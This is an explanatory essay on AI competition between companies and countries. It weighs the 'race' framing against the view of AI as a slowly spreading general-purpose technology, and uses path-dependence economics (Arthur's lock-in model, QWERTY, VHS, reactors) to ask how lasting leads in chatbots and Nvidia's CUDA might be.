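# Is AI competition a winner-takes-all race or a long process? Time horizons and path dependence in AI development

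## What it means to call AI development a race

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. The United States and China also have most of the research, investment, computing power and talent behind these models, according to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. Politicians and executives commonly describe the resulting competition as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

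A race has a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. The two finish lines most often proposed for AI development are artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task, and superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best human minds. Neither has an agreed test. Anyone could check whether a country had built an atomic bomb or put a man on the moon, but no two AI companies define "smarter than people" in the same way, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* points out. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the official term "artificial intelligence", and the title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order announces "The Era of Super Intelligence", which, taken literally, would mean that the race is already over.

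Winning a race with a clear finish line does not necessarily bring a lasting advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. After the moon landings, both superpowers pulled back from human exploration of space for decades. But four years is a long time in a war, and a temporary lead can matter a great deal if its holder uses it.

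### Several contests under one name

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different contests in mind. Companies compete for customers, and a customer who signs with one is often lost to another. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, describes this competition as close to zero-sum and argues that observers wrongly project it onto nations. A country can do well out of a technology invented abroad, while a company usually can't do well once a rival has taken its market.

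Countries, for their part, compete in several ways at once. The security scholars Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

- to innovate, which includes reaching AGI;
- to build AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- to build it into the economy;
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards;
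- a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid.

They judge the United States to be narrowly ahead in innovation but much less secure in the rest. China, for instance, installs more industrial robots than any other country and can move commercial technology into its military more easily. A country could therefore reach the frontier first and still fail to gain most of what it wanted from doing so.

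Chatham House divides AI competition into three races: towards the frontier, towards application (finding uses for the technology) and towards diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to users, firms and countries beyond those that developed it. For example, a bank could post contactless cards to all its customers within weeks, but the cards were little use until shops had bought readers. Chatham House expects China and many smaller countries to do better at application and diffusion than at the frontier, because those races cost less to enter.

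American officials have meant different things by "winning" the AI race. Under President Joe Biden, several officials worried that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. In the second Trump administration, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology and suggested 80 percent of the world as the mark. This is a market-share target, which a country can meet one year and miss the next, so meeting it would not end the competition.

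### The race view

In the race view, whoever first reaches a certain level of AI gains a lasting, perhaps decisive, advantage. The strongest form of this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom had in mind a single project, possibly small, whose system improved too fast for anyone else to respond.

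Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied the idea to the United States and China in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by decades in a few years. The essay offers the Gulf War of 1991 as a comparison, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable military advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI progress became explosive.

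Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that its systems were under control, but with a lead of two months it would have no time to spare and would probably rush. This is why he claims that every month of lead matters, though the claim is easily mistaken for a simple call to go faster.

The US government's version is looser. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. In September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether it should. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to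 keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The *AI Action Plan* bases its argument on standards and market size, and does not require one machine to suddenly surpass all competitors. Its argument could easily prove right and Bostrom's wrong, or the reverse, since a country might set the world's standards without ever gaining the kind of power Bostrom describes.

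The race view also has support beyond Americans who stand to gain from winning. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, treats AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China but describes a different contest for everyone else.

Both versions depend on a first-mover advantage, a benefit gained by being early, which may or may not last. For example, the first trader to arrive at a street market takes the pitch by the gate. That advantage lasts for decades if the council grants pitches for life, but only a day if traders queue again every morning.

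### The long-process view

On the long-process view, advantage builds up gradually through wide use and steady improvement, and early leads tend to fade. Its proponents usually think of AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Homes first used it for lighting and later for new inventions such as the refrigerator and the washing machine. The Bennett School essay adds that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

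*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, written before GPT-5 was released, compares AI with earlier technologies. Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity, and he got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford did well out of the car, and so, much later, did Toyota. Alexander treats nuclear weapons as the exception because a country either has them or doesn't. A country without stealth bombers still has bombers, only worse ones, and Alexander expects AI to be more like bombers, so that being two years behind means having somewhat weaker AI.

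Two academic works develop this view in more detail. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread the new technologies most widely, regardless of who invented them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly.

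Critics of the race framing can still think highly of AI. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical only of the decisive strategic advantage. He would rather the two countries tried to "win the AI future" than a race with "a shiny medal for first place". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think an American lead is worth having, as it is in any other global industry, but deny that it could become permanent by ordinary means. They argue that to win an arms race permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into lasting submission.

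Chinese policy documents mostly describe AI this way too. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the national AI+ Initiative, a programme to put AI to use across industries, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. This is decent evidence of what Beijing is trying to do now, but weaker evidence of what AI will become, since a government with fewer advanced chips has good reason to prefer a contest that depends less on them.

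The two views come with different time horizons, meaning the period over which people expect a competition to produce its result. (AI researchers also use the phrase for the length of task that a model can complete.) A shopkeeper in a price war may sell below cost if she expects her rival to close within a month, but if she expects the rival to be there in ten years, she needs to maintain the shop and look after her staff. Either plan is reasonable given what she expects, though the two expectations can't both be right.

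### Who gains from the word

Race language is useful to the people who use it. Transformer's article traces a decade of examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American technology firms would let Chinese ones pull ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models warned, on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the bill would hand China the lead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America "must win the AI war".

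Some people also benefit from describing AI competition as long or endless. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the competition a "long-term, infinite race" in April 2025 and also valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. A chip seller has good reason to prefer an endless contest to one in which Washington stops its sales. That November, Huang said China was going to win, blaming export restrictions among other things, and then revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind".

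But a motive does not make a claim false. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race*, notes that Huang may have an interest in making the claim, but also that others were saying the same thing. Transformer grants that some advocates of the race view are sincere. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. A cynic could read the essay as marketing for the fund, but starting such a fund is also what someone who believed the essay would do. Knowing who profits is a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

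A subtler worry is that talk of a race produces one. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how American and Chinese officials and internet users discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025. They describe a circle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. For example, American export rules led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, and DeepSeek did well with it. American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about investment, which each side can read as a threat and answer with more of its own.

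This seems right. It explains how two governments could end up rushing regardless of what the technology is like, but not whether the one that gets there first would keep any advantage.

### Whether a lead shrinks or grows

The two camps disagree less on that question than their tone suggests. Alexander makes an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes some threshold and then improves itself at enormous speed. Arbel and Tokson name the same possible exception, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build successively better ones), though they doubt that the returns would be steep enough to keep rivals from catching up. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months applies only if progress becomes explosive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that very fast changes in capability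 would probably give someone a decisive advantage, especially if the changes took the world by surprise, but that without them there was little reason to think AI exceptional.

The dispute is largely about what happens to a lead over time. Suppose a company or country is twelve months ahead. After three years, its lead will be six weeks if rivals halve the gap every year, or more than forty months if the gap grows by half every year.

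A lead can still matter even if the gap in months stays steady, though, because the same delay leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 percent of what the leader has, which is roughly Alexander's picture of the slightly worse bomber. If the measure doubles every month, that rival has one sixty-fourth, which looks more like Aschenbrenner's Gulf War.

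The answer may also differ from one contest to another. A lead in frontier models could shrink while a lead in chips or in the use of AI grew. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead by asking which capabilities it would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. The race view and the long-process view disagree about whether a lead shrinks or grows after it appears, and how fast.

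## How an early lead can settle which technology wins

A lead tends to grow when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. This happens because makers learn from experience, long production runs lower costs, and in some markets a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Many goods instead become less attractive as adoption grows. For example, the best sites for hydroelectric dams are developed first, so hydropower costs more as its use expands, and other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

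W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford University, built the best-known model of competition under increasing returns. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, some drivers use each side. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone has a strong reason to join it, and the whole island ends up driving on that side. An event as small as a dog running into the road could determine which side that is. Arthur published the final version of the model in 1989.

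### Arthur's model in numbers

The model has two technologies, A and B, and many buyers who arrive one at a time, each picking one technology and keeping it. Suppose the buyers are farmers replacing worn-out tractors, and A and B are two designs that any workshop may build. Hill farmers prefer A and lowland farmers prefer B. The two groups are the same size, and the farmers arrive in an unpredictable order. A farmer who needs a tractor now can't wait to see which design does better in the long run, so she takes whichever is worth more to her that day.

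That depends on her own taste and on how many farmers bought each design before her, because workshops learn a little from every tractor they build. Suppose a farmer values her favourite design at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier sale of a design adds 0.6 to its value. If the first four buyers happen to be hill farmers, A has four sales and B has none. A lowland farmer who arrives fifth would get 8 + (4 × 0.6) = 10.4 from A but only 10 from B, so she buys A even though her own taste favours B. Her purchase adds to A's lead, which gives the next lowland farmer even more reason to buy A, and nobody buys B again. The market has reached lock-in, a state in which an established technology or arrangement persists because people would lose too much by leaving it.

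Only the gap in sales matters here, so a lead of 104 to 100 has the same effect as a lead of four to nil. The market locks in once the gap reaches four, the first whole number above 3.33, which is the difference in taste (2) divided by the gain from each earlier sale (0.6).

Until the gap reaches four, every farmer buys her favourite. A's lead rises by one when a hill farmer arrives and falls by one when a lowland farmer does, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. This is a random walk, and it is certain to reach four in one direction or the other eventually. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix from the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation, treats the odds as a version of the "gambler's ruin" problem. At any point before then, A's chance of winning is the average of its chance one step up and its chance one step down, so the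 chance rises by the same amount with each step up. It is zero when A is four behind and 100 percent when A is four ahead, so each of the eight steps adds 12.5 percentage points.

| A's lead in sales | What a lowland farmer gains by choosing A over B | Her choice | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | B | 50% |
| 1 | −1.4 | B | 62.5% |
| 2 | −0.8 | B | 75% |
| 3 | −0.2 | B | 87.5% |
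| 4 | +0.4 | A | 100% |

When the two designs start level, each wins half the time, and it takes 16 buyers on average for one to win. A design that starts with a lead of two wins 75 percent of the time.

A small lead matters much less if increasing returns are weak. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces Arthur's own figures, which have the same values of 10 and 8 but add only 0.1 for each earlier adopter. Lock-in then requires a lead of 21, which takes 441 buyers on average to reach, and a lead of two gives the leader only a 55 percent chance of winning. The value of a head start therefore depends on how much each new user improves the product and how strongly people preferred the alternative to begin with.

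The more popular technology is more likely to win, but it can still lose. If 60 percent of the farmers in the first example came from the hills, B would take the entire market about one time in six.

### When the market stays shared

Now suppose that workshops learn nothing, so earlier sales add no value and farmers always buy their favourite design. One design may get ahead, but its lead grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 sales a typical lead is about 100, a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%, and the shares keep moving closer to half each.

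With diminishing returns, a technology becomes worse value as more people buy it. If each sale lowered a design's value by 0.6 instead of raising it, both hill farmers and lowland farmers would choose the design that was behind once the other led by four sales. The lead would keep falling back towards zero.

Arthur also mentions a case in between, which is probably common. Workshops may learn a lot from their first tractors and very little from their thousandth. If both designs eventually stop improving, buyers can go back to following their tastes and both can survive. In the farmers' example, if learning could never add more than 1.9 to a design's value, no lead would make up for a taste difference of 2.

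### Four properties of increasing returns

One of Arthur's four conclusions about markets with increasing returns is that the winner is unpredictable. An economist who knew every farmer's tastes and the value of each design could forecast that one design would take over, but not which one, because that depends on which farmers happen to choose first.

The outcome is also inflexible. When A is four sales ahead, a subsidy of 0.5 on B is enough to win back the lowland farmers. Ten sales later it takes more than 6.4, and the figure rises by another 0.6 with each tractor sold. Arthur warns that a government will struggle to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy will do nothing for the trailing technology and a large one will drive out the leading one. A government that knows which technology it wants does best to intervene at the start. This is an argument for acting early,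 but it requires the government to know which technology is better when people know least about either.

Third, the outcome depends on history. A wins if four hill farmers come first and four lowland farmers follow, and B wins if the order is reversed. Economists call it path dependence when later outcomes depend on early events, including small or accidental ones. Without increasing returns, the early accidents average out.

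Finally, the outcome may be inefficient, even if every buyer chooses sensibly. Arthur illustrates this with a second example in which all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 0.1 with each sale, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everyone picks A because it is worth more at the time of each purchase. The hundredth buyer gets about 20 from A, but would have got nearly 34 from B if everyone before her had bought B.

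In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think this last result depends on some odd assumptions. Arthur's technologies have no owners, and his buyers consider only today's payoff. If buyers knew the figures and knew that many others would also buy, they could all choose B from the start. An owner of B could also sell the first tractors at a loss and make the money back later. If A had an owner too, B's owner could afford a larger loss because B creates more value in the end.

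Puffert answers that nobody has such a table of figures for a new technology, and this seems the stronger argument when the technology really is new. Ownership does change the competition, though, because a company that expects a market to lock in has good reason to lose money for years to get ahead. Investors who believe in the company's technology will fund those losses just as readily if the technology is bad as if it is good.

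### Network effects and the second mover

A product has a network effect when each user gains from others using it too. A telephone, for example, is useless to the only person who has one. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro published the standard economic analysis of such markets in 1985. In Arthur's model, a tractor buyer cares only about past sales, but someone joining a network also has to guess how many people will join later. If everyone expects one network to win, they join it, and it wins. Expectations can therefore make a very small lead decisive, or let a product win that isn't ahead.

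Video recorders are the usual example. Liebowitz and Margolis describe how Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. A rival format, VHS, went on sale there in the summer of 1977. It could record for four hours, enough for an American football game, while Betamax could record for two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, despite having started second. Puffert adds that network effects then reinforced VHS's lead. Shops and manufacturers backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and video rental shops later stocked more films in the format that more people owned. Sony eventually gave up on Betamax.

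The same thing happened online. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute cites Facebook, which beat Myspace, and Google, which beat Yahoo and AltaVista, as companies that got ahead and then dominated. Both winners entered after their rivals were well established. Google was founded in 1998, when Yahoo and AltaVista already had millions of users, and Myspace was larger than Facebook until about 2008. Network effects seem to have protected the company that was ahead once most people had joined, rather than the one that came first.

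Social networks have a more direct network effect than search engines, because someone who quits Facebook leaves behind the friends who still use it. Search users benefit one another indirectly, because their clicks help the company improve its results and a large audience attracts the advertisers who fund the service. Increasing returns don't fully explain why Google has kept its lead for more than two decades. In 2024 a US court found that the company had unlawfully protected its monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers.

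Other digital markets changed leader more than once. Lotus 1-2-3 displaced VisiCalc as the leading spreadsheet, and Microsoft's Excel then displaced Lotus. Netscape's web browser lost to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which lost to Google's Chrome. Messaging apps and phone operating systems have stayed contested. Many people use several messaging apps on the same phone. iPhones and Android phones each have so many apps that a few thousand more would change few buyers' minds, which is Arthur's case of returns that level off. Network effects need to be strong to hold people who can try a rival in an afternoon without giving up the old product, as users of AI assistants usually can.

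### The keyboard dispute

The most famous case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who worked on a typewriter for six years. Its typebars kept jamming, so he rearranged the keys to keep the bars apart. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics moved the letter R into the top row so that salesmen could impress customers by quickly typing "TYPE WRITER" using only that row.

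This lead was small, with probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon introduced typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these also had ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words on the home row, where a typist's fingers rest. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY.

David attributes the dominance of Remington's keyboard to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on that keyboard from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had. Changing a machine's layout was getting cheaper while retraining typists was not, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David lists three conditions that together produce lock-in: parts that have to fit each other (here, machines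 and skills), costs that fall as more people use the system, and investments that are hard to undo.

David also calls QWERTY "the wrong system", a claim that drew criticism. He was comparing it with a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that switching to this layout would recover the cost of retraining typists within their first ten days back at full-time work.

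Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Dvorak, the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert during the war, seems to have run the trials himself, and he stood to profit from the patent. The official report doesn't give enough detail to show that the comparison was fair. In 1956 the US General Services Administration ran its own trial and found QWERTY at least as efficient (*The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Interesting Thing of the Day). That trial wasn't very strong either, with about ten typists in each group, and Dvorak's supporters accuse the man who led it of bias.

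Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent. Puffert reports an estimate of about ten percent from the design expert Donald Norman. Even a ten percent advantage would probably not justify retraining an experienced typist, though it might make Dvorak worthwhile for a child who hasn't yet learned to type.

But a keyboard can be good and still owe its success to an early accident. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never tested David's account of the typing schools. They suggest that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but offer no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. QWERTY is therefore fairly good evidence that a small lead can last for more than a century, but it is poor evidence that such a lead can leave everyone with a much worse product.

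### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters, but argue that economists conflate three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm. Driving on the left is an example, since driving on the right would have been just as good. In the second degree, people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people end up with the worse option even though a better one was feasible and they knew, or could have found out, that it was better.

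They regard the first two degrees of path dependence as common and unremarkable. Only the third would show that markets fail, and they doubt that anyone has found a convincing example. David (1997) replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that the three degrees are of limited use to historians and misleading for policy.

Britain's coal wagons may be an example of third-degree path dependence. They were tiny compared with those in other countries, and the economist Thorstein Veblen was already making fun of them in 1915. Puffert cites research by Peter Scott, who found that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons and had a legal right to have them carried, and a railway would save little until most of the small wagons were gone. The small wagons remained in use until the government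 nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. Scott didn't calculate what it would have cost to change the law sooner, so it is still unclear whether this case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

The degrees of path dependence help judge whether a choice left society worse off, but they don't measure who gained from it. As Puffert notes, the winner of a contest over standards may collect profits for years even if the losing standard was no better. Betamax's defeat hurt Sony even if VHS was the efficient choice. For a company or country deciding whether to hurry, who gains can matter more than whether the best technology won.

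### Nuclear reactors and the cost of haste

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Robin Cowan's 1990 study, as Puffert summarises it, attributes this to a hurried choice. Engineers had developed the design for submarines. During the Cold War, showing quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses was politically valuable, and this overrode the search for the most efficient reactor. Once engineers had experience with light-water reactors, they could build the next one more cheaply and reliably than an unfamiliar design, so light water remained the rational choice.

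Cowan argues there are sound scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs could have turned out better with the same amount of development. We can't be sure, because none of them received that much. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept building reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

The case differs from QWERTY because the winner got its start from a political contest rather than from the order in which customers arrived. Cowan later modelled competition between technologies whose merits are still unknown. Each trial of a technology improves it and also reveals how good it is. Private buyers tend to choose whatever looks best at the time, so they may stop experimenting too soon. A planner who cared about the long run would fund more trials of the alternatives, though a planner in a race might well not do so.

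### How lock-in ends

Users leave an established technology when the benefit of switching outweighs the expense and effort, so lock-in can end because switching gets easier or because the benefit grows. Converters make switching easier. In the 1890s the rotary converter let power companies connect direct-current and alternating-current systems, so they no longer had to scrap one to use the other. Excel could open Lotus files, so an office could change its spreadsheet program and keep its old work. But a converter only helps with the part it converts. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but typists still had to learn the new layout, and David did not expect many people to use it.

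A large enough improvement can also make switching worthwhile. Google's search results were a lot better than AltaVista's, and people had little to lose by trying them. The improvement often comes with a new generation of technology, which starts a new contest. VHS beat Betamax and then lost to the DVD. The electronics companies had learned from the earlier fight and agreed on a common DVD standard in advance to avoid another one.

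When everyone wants to switch but nobody wants to go first, they need to switch together. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right in one morning. Railways have made similar switches in gauge, the distance between the rails. Puffert describes how North American companies, which used six common gauges in the 1870s, cooperated to adopt a single standard once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile.

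Agreeing on a common standard gets harder as a network grows. Spain built its railways to a wider gauge than France when few people foresaw how much traffic would cross the border. By the time the difference became a serious nuisance, Spain had so much track that converting it would have cost an estimated $5 billion, and it kept the wider gauge.

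## What could become hard to reverse in AI

Lock-in in AI can be partial, as it was on Spain's railways. Their wide gauge tied them to a design but not to any one maker of locomotives, since any firm could build engines to fit the track. In AI, a business may depend on one company for its models. A whole industry may depend on one design, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all chatbots, while dozens of companies compete to build it. A country may switch freely between five suppliers and still depend on the United States, or on China, if all five are based there. An institution, such as a law or a technical standard, may last long after the companies that lobbied for it have gone.

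### Chatbots and their customers

People who use chatbots seem fairly free to switch. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama, thinks the history of the internet is a poor guide to this market because Facebook's users had to be where their friends were. As he told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude, and so far switching between them is relatively easy. He thinks it is far from certain that one company will take most of the market, although AI companies are valued and spend as if one will. He also doubts that most people will need the best model, just as most drivers can manage with a car that does 100 miles an hour even if a racing driver wants one that does 500. His exceptions are cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work at all.

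Furman had argued earlier that easy switching forces companies to pass improvements on to users. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes his evidence that the standard subscription stayed at $20 a month for three years while the product got much better. He also points out that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

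*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on switching, drawn from the card payments of 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. Fewer customers stayed with an AI provider for a year than with many other subscriptions. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) gives the share who stayed by company: about 45 percent for OpenAI, 30 percent for Anthropic and just over 20 percent for Google. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who switch to it rises by about a quarter. The number of Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6.

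Some customers who cancel return to a free version or give up on chatbots instead of moving to a rival. A company can also lose customers quickly and stay ahead by replacing them. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of American consumers paid for at least one of the four main services and 2.4 percent paid for OpenAI's, according to Egan and colleagues, so more than four in five paying customers were still paying OpenAI.

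ChatGPT's lead is smaller when free users are counted too. By the end of May 2026, it had 46.4 percent of users worldwide, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to figures from analytics firm Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. ChatGPT kept growing even as its share fell. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that its weekly users rose from 900 million in February to about 1.2 billion in November. Over the year to October, Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2 percent to 11.7 percent.

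That is a lot of movement for a market that is supposed to be locking in. Users can easily leave any one of the leading products, but most of the movement is among three companies. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* estimates that the combined share of usage held by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85 percent in 2025 to about 91 percent in 2026.

The fixed cost of training helps explain this. A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, so the cost per user falls as the audience grows. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites estimates that the computing cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both now old models. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments,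 and some analysts doubt DeepSeek's cost claims. High fixed costs limit how many companies can compete, but they don't determine which of those companies wins.

Companies also learn where a model fails from users' conversations and corrections, and Taboga points out that a rival can't buy these records. But Claude has gained ground despite ChatGPT's huge audience, which suggests that this advantage isn't decisive. Rivals may also be able to recover some of the benefit through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

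### What makes a provider harder to leave

A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and past projects is harder to replace than one that starts afresh each time. At the start of 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) presents this as a possible way to keep customers, but the card data end in April, which is too early to tell whether it works.

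*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment on one part of the cost of switching providers. The researchers sent the same long history to two providers, one that had already processed it and one that had not. For a history of 200,000 tokens, the new provider's first charge was about 26 times the old provider's charge for another message, because the old provider had kept a processed copy and charged much less for reusing it. If the old provider had also needed to process the history from the beginning, the new one would have been 44 percent cheaper. A customer who switches therefore loses the discount once and can then build it up again with the new provider. The memory that a company has compiled about a user may be harder to move, because it is stored on the company's own servers.

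Businesses usually have more to move when they switch AI models, because they have connected AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using other software) to their databases, set permissions and tested everything with a particular model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11 percent of teams changed provider in a year. But over roughly the same period, the share of enterprises using three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 percent. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, so as "not to be beholden to any one model provider".

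A firm may have a spare supplier without using it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms concentrate their use on one model, even though the leading models change often. Still, being able to switch gives a firm more bargaining power. Firms' preferences also seem to be shifting. Among American businesses that pay through the financial platform Ramp, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by May 2026, with 41 percent against 39 percent, and OpenAI was gaining again by August, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026).

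Developers who can easily switch models do so on a large scale. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives them access to many companies' models through one connection. Taboga estimates that the share of its traffic going to the closed models of the four leading American developers fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, although usage of those models nearly tripled. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) warns that OpenRouter attracts the buyers who care most about being able to leave, and that large companies with tested systems switch more slowly.

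Technical changes could make it easier or harder for firms to switch AI providers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that software that routes requests between models may make firms less dependent on one provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says the same of the Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting models to tools, but adds that stored memory could make switching harder even as prices fall.

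Easy switching today could also be part of a plan to make switching difficult later. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes a pattern economists call "invest then harvest", in which companies charge little while winning customers and more once those customers are stuck. A subscription price that has stayed at $20 fits this pattern as well as it fits Furman's account. A researcher quoted by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) thinks the market is too unsettled for anyone to commit fully to one provider, and advises customers to use several tools or at least stay flexible. If customers kept leaving at the same rate once assistants had years of memories about them and handled much of their work, that would be good evidence for Furman's account.

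### Nvidia's chips and the software written for them

Nvidia's position is harder to challenge, partly because of CUDA, a software platform that it introduced in 2006 and that is made only for its own chips. CUDA lets programmers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, for other kinds of calculation. Since then, Nvidia has written large libraries of optimized routines for CUDA, universities have taught it, and researchers have published code that depends on it. A rival chip with equally fast specifications may still perform worse in practice until someone has rewritten the routines and found the bugs. David's three conditions for the QWERTY keyboard all apply to CUDA: the parts have to fit together, wider use lowers costs, and the investment is hard to undo.

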